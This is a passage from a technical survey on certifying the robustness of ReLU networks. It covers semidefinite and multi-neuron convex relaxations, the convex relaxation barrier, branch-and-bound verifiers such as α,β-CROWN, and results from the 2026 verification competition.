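If A is parallel to E and a is positive, then ‖A‖ = a and the bound is exact. A perpendicular component makes A longer without changing a, and the relaxation then allows the neuron an output larger than its true one. The input constraint −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 becomes ‖X‖ ≤ 1, which limits how long A can be.

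For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation is no tighter than the triangle. At a = 0 it allows an output of up to √(−lu)/2, while the triangle allows up to −lu/(u − l). The two limits are equal when l = −u, and otherwise the triangle's is lower. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, for example, the semidefinite limit is 0.22 and the triangle's is 0.10. Many later semidefinite methods therefore add the triangle's upper line as a constraint.

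The advantage appears when neurons share inputs. In g, the neuron inputs are A₁ = X₁ + X₂ and A₂ = X₁ − X₂. Adding the bounds on the two outputs gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (‖A₁‖ + ‖A₂‖)/2.

If both lengths could be 2, the largest value either can take, this would be the triangle bound x₁ + 2. But A₁ and A₂ are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides X₁ and X₂, so

‖A₁‖² + ‖A₂‖² = 2(‖X₁‖² + ‖X₂‖²) ≤ 4.

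If the squares of two numbers add up to at most 4, the numbers add up to at most 2√2, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + √2. Changing the off-diagonal entry X₁ · X₂ can lengthen one diagonal of the parallelogram only by shortening the other, and the triangle relaxation has no variable that represents this tradeoff.

Reading P as a table of average products shows that the bound is attained. Let x take the values (1, 1) and (1, −1) with equal weight. At (1, 1), let z₁ = (1 + √2 + 1)/2 ≈ 1.71 and z₂ = (1 + √2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.71, and at (1, −1) let the two values be swapped. The real network outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) at these points. For the first neuron, z₁² is ½ less than z₁a₁ at the first point and ½ more at the second. The relaxation allows these errors because they cancel, and it requires z₁² = z₁a₁ to hold only on average.

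For a square of radius ε, the bound is (1 + √2)ε, so the semidefinite relaxation certifies the network up to a radius of about 1.04, compared with 0.83 for the triangle relaxation.

The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and random weights of ±1, and bound the sum of the activations over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. The linear bound is always at least md/2. The semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, with probability close to 1. When m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows like √d.

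### Results on networks trained in other ways

In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using three fully connected networks trained without it. Two of the networks had 500 hidden neurons each. One of these was trained by Wong and Kolter's method, and the other with a penalty on a bound on the network's gradient. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on PGD examples. The table gives each network's error under a PGD attack and the share of images that each method failed to certify.

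| Training method | PGD error | Semidefinite | Triangle | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Triangle bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD examples | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The semidefinite relaxation helps little on a network whose training had already tightened the triangles. On a typical image, only 20 per cent of that network's hidden neurons can switch between on and off, compared with 75 per cent in the network trained with the gradient penalty. For the PGD-trained network, the relaxation shows that the worst-case error is between 9 and 18 per cent. Some of the uncertified images may be vulnerable, since their average margin under attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for certified images. The triangles certify no images on this network, partly because the hidden-layer bounds for both relaxations came from interval arithmetic.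 The backward pass of the previous section would have given the triangles tighter bounds.

### When the relaxation is exact

The relaxation is exact when its solution is unique and has rank one, so that all the vectors are parallel to E. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, looked for conditions that guarantee this in a modified attack problem. The adversary wants the smallest ℓ2 perturbation of the clean input x̂ that brings the activations of the last hidden layer within a distance r of a target ẑ. For one neuron, the relaxation of a feasible problem is exact if and only if

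r ≥ |ẑ| or r < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

With x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the relaxation is exact for r below ½ and for r of 1 or more, but not in between.

For a layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves exactness in the trivial case where the clean input already meets the target, and also when

r < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min²/(2rκ).

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. The inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. Roughly, the layer must be able to reach the target, and the clean input must not be too far from it.

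The usual margin problem does not meet these conditions. The second condition requires r to be small, but a negative margin defines a half-space of activations, which corresponds to a ball with infinite r. The example g has only one hidden layer, yet its relaxation gap is 0.41.

The relaxation is exact even less often with more layers. Zhang shows why with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x). The relaxed output of the first ReLU can keep a component perpendicular to E, which gives the second ReLU a longer input vector. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and has the value 0 in the relaxed problem. The first output can then reach 0.5 and the second about 0.60, even if we add the constraint 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1. A verifier can remove the second ReLU because its input is never negative, but the same lengthening occurs at unstable neurons. In tests on a convolutional MNIST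 network, Zhang found the relaxation exact in every case with one layer and in none with two or more.

### Size, time and numerical failure

The matrix P has one row for each input coordinate and each neuron, plus one extra row. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, P has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. The standard solvers are interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the feasible set. Their computation per step grows with the cube of the number of rows, and their memory use grows with the square. For a network with 65,000 neurons, a single copy of P would need about 34 gigabytes.

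Certifying an example also requires solving a separate program for each rival class. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per example on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports 329 minutes per image for the same relaxation on a six-core processor, or roughly 35 minutes per rival class.

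Depth causes a different problem, which Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. Interior-point methods need a feasible matrix whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. Without one, they may be unable to confirm an optimum and can return a wrong value. Ueda and colleagues computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be, for networks with 20 neurons per layer and MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. The average fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. A solver using 512-bit arithmetic completed this calculation in 98 per cent of cases with eight layers, 18 per cent with ten and none with sixteen.

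Their modified formulations solved 88 per cent of the problems on which existing methods had failed. They attribute the failures partly to the constraints that set upper and lower bounds on each neuron, which they argue do harm and bring no benefit. This conflicts with the 2018 experiments, where removing such constraints from the hidden layers left more than 90 per cent of images uncertified. Together, the results suggest that these constraints can tighten the relaxation's bound but also make it harder to compute.

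### A semidefinite correction for ℓ2 perturbations

The backward pass of the previous section scales to large networks but can be very loose for ℓ2 perturbations. It derives its lines for the ReLUs from a box around the ℓ2 ball, and in n dimensions the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes of these lines and use a semidefinite relaxation to recompute the constants for the ball itself. For a layer with coefficients c on its outputs, slopes t, centre x̂ and radius ε, they prove that

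cᵀReLU(x) ≥ tᵀx − ½[λ(ε² − ‖x̂‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − tᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, tᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

This is true for every t and every λ > 0. The method adds one number, λ, per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation adds a matrix.

When the centre is 0, the best λ reduces the constant to −ε‖min(c − t, t, 0)‖₂. The box method gives the ℓ1 norm instead, which can be up to √n times as large. On the unit disc, for example, the box method bounds ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) by (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, while the corrected bound is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.71, which has the smallest valid constant for that slope.

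Chiu and colleagues added the correction to α-CROWN, a program that runs the backward pass and optimises the shares α by gradient ascent. They measured certified accuracy (100 per cent minus the certified error) on 200 images per network and used accuracy under PGD as the upper limit.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Full semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
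| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | too slow |

The largest network has about 65,000 neurons. On the smallest one, the full relaxation almost reaches the PGD limit while SDP-CROWN falls well short of it, so using a single parameter per layer makes the bounds considerably looser. Chiu and colleagues had also retrained all the networks to keep the product of their layer norms small. That product alone, which takes about a second to compute, certifies 47.5 per cent of the images on the large CIFAR-10 network. The results may not hold for networks trained without this restriction.

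### Forbidding negative products

A tighter relaxation splits each neuron's input a into non-negative parts z and n, with a = z − n and zn = 0. Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that certification becomes an exact convex problem if P must equal BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. Even testing whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard, so the doubly non-negative relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

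In the example g, this excludes the solution that gave 2.41, whose entry for n₁n₂ is −0.21 even though neither n₁ nor n₂ can be negative in the real network. No other matrix attains that value, 1 + √2, so the new bound is strictly smaller. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) plots the feasible sets for the same two neurons and finds that the new set lies strictly inside the old one.

Writing P = YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, reduces the computation because the number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But the problem in Y is not convex, and a local search may stop before it reaches the global optimum. The worst-case margin it finds is then too high, which could produce a false certificate. The result is valid only after a second calculation proves that it is the global optimum of the relaxation. The proof requires a matrix built from the dual variables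 to be positive semidefinite. Many sets of dual variables fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail this test even when another would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the set that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their method matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases, and no suboptimal solution passed the test. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances across the networks they tried, which had random weights and at most a few layers. It is not known whether this holds for trained networks. Finding the dual variables still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so only the first half of the method takes little computation. In a separate timing test, the interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden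 layers of 11 neurons.

### Constraining only selected pairs

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, instead give up some tightness for speed. They start from the triangles and add variables for a few selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their main tests. For each selected pair they require P[ij]² ≤ P[ii]P[jj], a condition that every positive semidefinite matrix satisfies. They also add McCormick inequalities, which bound a product linearly using the ranges of its two factors. The result is a second-order cone program, which is much easier to solve than a semidefinite one. It remains sound because the actual activations satisfy every added constraint, and the method allows an interval of possible values for the products it leaves out.

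If we include every product in the example g, these constraints imply z₁² ≤ 2 + 2x₂ and z₂² ≤ 2 − 2x₂. Then z₁ + z₂ is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which is tighter than the bound of 3 from the triangle relaxation but not enough to certify the network.

Maleki and colleagues compared the relaxations at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on the MNIST network trained with the gradient penalty. The triangle relaxation certified 12.31 per cent of images, the cone relaxation 52.31 per cent in 0.31 minutes per image, and the full semidefinite relaxation 86.15 per cent in 329 minutes. PGD attacks showed that at most 90 per cent could be certified.

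They also compared the cone relaxation with α,β-CROWN, which adds a search over ReLU branches to the backward pass. On networks trained for certification, certified accuracy mostly differed by a percentage point or two, usually in favour of the cone relaxation. The cone relaxation took about as long as α,β-CROWN on MNIST and more than twice as long on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN is complete in principle, so its results also depend on the limits of 120 seconds per property and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory.

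### One program for all classes

Solving a separate program for each rival class takes too much computation on datasets with many classes. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines these programs into one by adding a selector βⱼ for each rival class j. The selectors are 0 or 1 and sum to 1, and the program minimises z_y − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ. Before relaxation, its optimum is the smallest margin over all rival classes, so a single non-negative lower bound on it certifies the image against all of them.

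They also divide P into smaller matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers, and use substitution to eliminate most neurons that are always on. This substitution creates products between distant layers that the smaller matrices do not contain. They replace these products with linear bounds, which makes the relaxation somewhat looser.

The benefit of the combined program depends on the network. On a CIFAR-100 network with 100 classes, it took 2,091 seconds per image, while a class-by-class method took 92,776 seconds on the one image tried. The network was weak, classifying only 139 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the combined program certified 121 of those. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the combined program certified 71 images, compared with 56 for the class-by-class method, and took less than half the time. With nine layers of 100 neurons, it certified only 25,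 compared with 41, and took longer.

### Saving the costly method for the hard cases

Many images do not need a semidefinite program at all. Maleki and Adibi run a cheap verifier first and pass on only the images it cannot certify. All the verifiers examine the same network, so a certificate from any of them is valid. This differs from the cascades of networks in the previous section, where a perturbation could change which network gave the answer. The set of certified images is the union of what the individual verifiers certify, and the average time with two stages is

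T₁ + (share left uncertified by the first stage) × T₂.

On the network trained with the gradient penalty, they report that the linear program certified 42 per cent of images. The cascade therefore cut the semidefinite running time by 42 per cent and still certified 88 per cent of images, as many as the semidefinite method alone. On the network trained on the triangle bound, the linear program certified 82 per cent of images, so the cascade cut the running time by 82 per cent.

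Maleki and colleagues later applied the same idea to each rival class separately, with the cone relaxation as a middle stage. An image may need the semidefinite program for only one or two of its nine rival classes, and the procedure stops as soon as every verifier fails to rule out one class. This reduced the time per image from 329 to 71 minutes with no loss of certified accuracy. Leaving out constraints that barely affect the semidefinite bound reduced it further, to 45 minutes. The bound remains valid because removing constraints only enlarges the feasible set.

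How much a cascade saves depends on its first stage, and the published figures for that stage disagree. At the same radius and on nominally the same network, the linear program certified 3 per cent of images in 2018, 42 per cent in Maleki and Adibi's tests, and 12 per cent in tests by Maleki and colleagues.

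## Tightening the bound with joint constraints and branching

Semidefinite relaxations take too much computation for most large networks, so most current verifiers keep to linear bounds. They tighten these bounds by adding linear inequalities that link several neurons, or by splitting the problem into cases with fewer unstable neurons. Both methods take more computation than Wong and Kolter's backward pass. That pass solves the triangle relaxation only approximately, so one might hope that solving it exactly would give a tight enough bound.

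### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues tested this hope in 2019. They first described a framework that covers the linear methods known at the time. Each of these methods replaces a non-linear function σ with two constraints,

σ_low(a) ≤ z ≤ σ_up(a),

where σ_low is convex and σ_up is concave. For the ReLU the triangle is the tightest choice, so no method in the framework can beat the triangle relaxation solved to optimality. An earlier proposal worked instead with the dual of the original non-convex problem, which looks as if it should give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues prove that its optimum is the same. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. The semidefinite relaxation lies outside the framework.

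To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly. The bounds l and u on each hidden neuron are themselves optima of relaxed problems, so this takes two linear programs per hidden neuron and then one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran PGD and an exact mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives some of their MNIST results. Its last two columns show certified errors, with a range where the exact solver ran out of time.

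| Training, hidden layers | ℓ∞ radius | PGD | Mixed-integer solver | Triangles, exact | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD examples, 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| PGD examples, 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Triangle bound, 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

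On the first three networks, solving the relaxation exactly lowered the certified error by 7 to 10 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. The mixed-integer solver proved that the second network's worst-case error is at most 34.37 per cent. At least 27 points of its 61.59 per cent certified error are therefore false alarms, which no method in the framework can remove. The gap is small only on the network whose training had already tightened the triangle relaxations.

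A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks trained conventionally or on PGD examples, this radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD found a harmful perturbation. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap may arise because PGD can miss harmful perturbations at smaller radii.

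Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness partly to errors at single neurons, which build up over the layers, and partly to the relaxation treating the inputs to a layer's neurons as if they filled a box.

### Constraints that link several variables

The example g shows what the box leaves out. Its neuron inputs a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2, but they cannot both be large, because

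|a₁| + |a₂| = 2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≤ 2.

The pair (a₁, a₂) therefore stays inside a diamond that fills only half of the box. Since ReLU(a) is never larger than |a|, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. Adding this inequality to the linear program lowers the bound on g from 3 to 2, the exact maximum.

The inequality depends on the diamond. If we knew only the two separate ranges, a₁ = a₂ = 2 would be possible, and the smallest convex set for the pair of neurons would be the product of the two triangles. Joint constraints therefore help only when they use a region for (a₁, a₂) that is tighter than a box.

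*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It relates the neuron's output to all the variables that feed it, and not only to their weighted sum a. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 gives

z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂,

and adding these cancels x₂ and again gives 2. The triangle's upper line for the first neuron, (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, is only the average of the valid bounds 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. The paper builds two verification algorithms on such inequalities. In its tests, the faster one performed better than the best possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

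### Why joint constraints are not enough

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint constraints do not guarantee an exact bound, however many are used. This holds even for an idealised relaxation that takes each layer in turn and computes the convex hull of its inputs and outputs, considering all neurons together, which is as tight as any layer-by-layer relaxation can be.

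For a network with one hidden layer, such as g, this relaxation is exact, because a linear margin has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Computing the hull must then be NP-hard in general, since the hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange needs only one hidden layer. With a second hidden layer, the relaxation can fail even if the hulls are available. Mao and colleagues give an example on the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1. The first layer computes

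u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the second computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which four ReLUs can express. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the network never produces u = (1, 1). Its smallest output is 1. But (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains those two points contains it as well, and there the output would be 0. The constraints for the second layer cannot exclude (1, 1), because they only describe what that layer does with each u that the first relaxation allows.

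For every input polytope and every number T, Mao and colleagues construct a ReLU network on which the idealised bound is off by at least T. Such large errors are possible because multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant.

Treating several layers together does not help either. Suppose a relaxation computes the convex hull over every run of αL consecutive layers in a network of L layers, for some fixed α below 1. Mao and colleagues insert layers that copy u unchanged between the two halves of the example until no run reaches from one half to the other, so the relaxation loses the same information as before. It is exact for every network only at α = 1, where it computes the hull of the whole network and so has to solve the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend it to other common activation functions,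 including the sigmoid and tanh.

By the theorem, each relaxation is inexact for some networks, but it may be exact for another network that computes the same function. On the unit square, for example, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives this an upper bound of 1.5. Relating the neuron's output z to x₂ adds the constraint z ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound of 1. The paper cites a theorem by Baader and colleagues that no single-neuron relaxation of the older kind is exact for any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

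Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network, there is another network that computes the same outputs on the given input set and for which the idealised relaxation with joint constraints is exact. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. Building these layers requires already knowing the values that certification is meant to find, so the result is of no direct use for certification. It leaves open the possibility of training networks that suit such relaxations.

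The idealised relaxation also becomes exact if we divide the input set into polytopes whose images remain convex polytopes at every layer. Practical verifiers divide it this way by branching, and they need to bound each part quickly.

### Linear bound propagation with adjustable slopes

CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, runs Wong and Kolter's backward pass with a different lower line z ≥ αa for each unstable neuron. It sets α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 otherwise, to leave the smaller area, whereas Wong and Kolter use a line parallel to the triangle's upper edge. For l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxed set has area 2 with CROWN's line z ≥ a and area 3 with the parallel line z ≥ 0.75a.

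α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound itself, because a small area does not guarantee the best bound on the margin. For g, the lower bound with slopes α₁ and α₂ is −2 max(α₁, α₂), so gradient ascent moves both slopes towards 0 and raises the bound from −1 to the true minimum of 0. The bound is sound whenever the method stops, but it cannot exceed the barrier, and the upper bound on g stays at 3.

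### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts from such a bound. If that bound fails to certify the network, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's pre-activation satisfies a ≤ 0 and one where a ≥ 0. Neither subproblem needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. The verifier bounds both, discards any whose margin is provably positive and splits the others again. In the worst case it checks every combination of branches, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

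On g, splitting only the first neuron does not improve the overall bound:

- If a₁ ≤ 0, then z₁ = 0 and the triangle for the second neuron gives at most 2. This is below 2.5, so the verifier can discard the case.
- If a₁ ≥ 0, then z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and adding the triangle bound (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 for z₂ gives 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. At (1, 1) this is still 3.

Splitting the second neuron in the remaining case gives z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ when a₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + x₂ when a₂ ≤ 0. Both are at most 2. The overall bound is now exact, and three final subproblems certify the network.

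A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the square along x₂ = 0 narrows the ranges of both neurons and lowers the bound to 8/3 in each half. Input splitting works well when a network has only a few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose development a team at the University of Illinois leads, combines adjustable slopes with branching. A second set of parameters, β, brings the split constraints into the backward pass. In the case a ≥ 0, any β ≥ 0 satisfies

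margin ≥ margin − βa,

because βa is not negative. The backward pass then uses the coefficient μ − β on the neuron's input instead of μ. In the case a ≤ 0, the coefficient is β instead of 0. As with the slopes, every allowed value of β gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent looks for a good one.

This design suits graphics cards because a backward pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications. All subproblems share the same weight matrices, so the card can bound a large batch of them at once. General linear programming solvers do not exploit this parallelism nearly as well.

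### Exponential growth and branching rules

In the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the size of the network, so parallel hardware can't keep up. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of m copies of g with separate inputs, and the verifier must prove that the sum stays below 2m + 0.5. The true maximum is 2m, but the triangle bound is 3m. Each copy contributes 3 to the bound until the verifier has split it into the three cases above, each of which contributes 2. A subproblem is finished only when every copy has been split this way, so branching on neurons needs at least 3ᵐ final subproblems. With 20 copies, which have 40 hidden neurons in total, that is about 3.5 billion. Adding 20 inequalities of the form z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, one for each copy, would solve the same problem without branching.

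In this example every copy contributes equally to the looseness, so the order of the splits makes no difference. In trained networks a few neurons often cause much of the looseness, and verifiers use branching rules to find them. The backward pass already helps identify these neurons, since each unstable neuron lowers the bound by a constant that depends on its range and its coefficient μ. Suppose g had ten more unstable neurons with output weights of 0.001. A rule that split these first would create 1,024 subproblems and hardly change the bound, whereas a rule based on the constants would start with the two neurons that affect the bound most.

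Joint constraints can also reduce the number of subproblems. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with their idealised relaxation never needs more final subproblems in the worst case than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. They count a subproblem as closed only when its bound is known to be exact, whereas a practical verifier stops as soon as the margin is positive, as in the case a₁ ≤ 0 above. The difference in practice may therefore be smaller. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that link several neurons, so Mao and colleagues' statement that existing verifiers bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations is no longer quite true.

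In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use branching rules to decide where to place joint constraints. The rule identifies a small group of neurons whose triangle relaxations are too loose. The method computes joint constraints for these neurons instead of splitting them, and keeps adjustable single-neuron bounds for the rest of the network. The resulting bounds are sound and never looser than the initial single-neuron bounds. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. With the method, Marabou solved 49 per cent more problems and took 17 per cent less time than without it. They compared it with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so the results do not show how it would perform against α,β-CROWN.

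### Using each split to narrow other neurons

A split also restricts the inputs that remain possible, so it can narrow the range of every other neuron. But verifiers have mostly computed the hidden-layer bounds l and u only once, before branching, because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced two faster ways to update these bounds.

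Consider a neuron with input 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 on the square from −1 to 1, where its largest value is 3.5. Suppose the verifier has already switched off another neuron with input x₁ + x₂ + 1, so that x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. "Complete clipping" subtracts a multiple β ≥ 0 of this constraint:

2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + 0.5 − β.

By the dual-norm argument, the right-hand side is at most |2 − β| + |1 − β| + 0.5 − β on the square. This expression is piecewise linear in β, so its minimum over β ≥ 0 is either at 0 or where a coefficient vanishes, here 1 or 2. The minimum is −0.5, at β = 2. The neuron is therefore always off in this subproblem and needs no triangle relaxation or further split. Finding the exact solution takes about n log n steps for n inputs and one constraint. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and may miss the best combination, but any non-negative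 multipliers give a valid bound.

"Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box instead. Since x₂ ≥ −1, the constraint implies x₁ ≤ 0, and likewise x₂ ≤ 0. On the smaller square, where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 0, the neuron's input is at most 0.5, so the neuron remains unstable. This bound is looser, but the verifier computes the smaller box only once and can use it for every neuron in the network. If no point of the original box satisfies the constraint, the verifier discards the subproblem.

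Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with similar errors in the bounds. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full new pass could take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for updating the bounds on a clipped box. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent. Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN.

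### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition that provides the broadest comparison of verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal price, and most teams chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, up from 16 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

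α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, came first again. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it combines adjustable slopes, exact solvers and branch and bound on a graphics card. PyRAT solved 2,679 problems and NeuralSAT 2,637.

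The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks. Time limits marked "average" are a benchmark's total time divided by its number of problems.

| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 128 hidden neurons, 30 inputs | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
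| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 2.5–3.8 million weights | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual, 3.6 million weights | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 weights | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million weights | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks trained for certification | Convolutional | 6 min (average) | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems let the adversary change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. The organisers of the image benchmarks had left out most images that CROWN certifies easily, so these shares are not certified accuracies.

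Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much branching helps. SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It produced 544 proofs in the whole track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and none on CIFAR-100, compared with 127. Branching does not explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and an exact solver.

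Two of the benchmarks are relevant to the theory. One encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer, much as in the hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange. Four tools solved all 100 problems. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern solvers. The other benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its problems, but PyRAT solved only 94 and SuperSimple 52. How hard a function is to certify thus depends on how the network expresses it, as the results of Mao and colleagues suggest.

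Unsolved cases also make trained networks hard to compare. The competition's hardest image problems come from six networks that Kaulen trained for certification and tested on 10,000 images each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, with 6.58 per cent of images timing out. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28 per cent, with 14.33 per cent timing out. True robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.62 per cent for the standard network and 74.61 per cent for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust.

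The competition can also reveal unsound tools, though not reliably. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore contains harmful perturbations that its designers placed where PGD is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN received one.

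There is no such check for the vision transformers, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Since ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, its 200 proofs need confirmation.

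## Why looser bounds can train better certified networks

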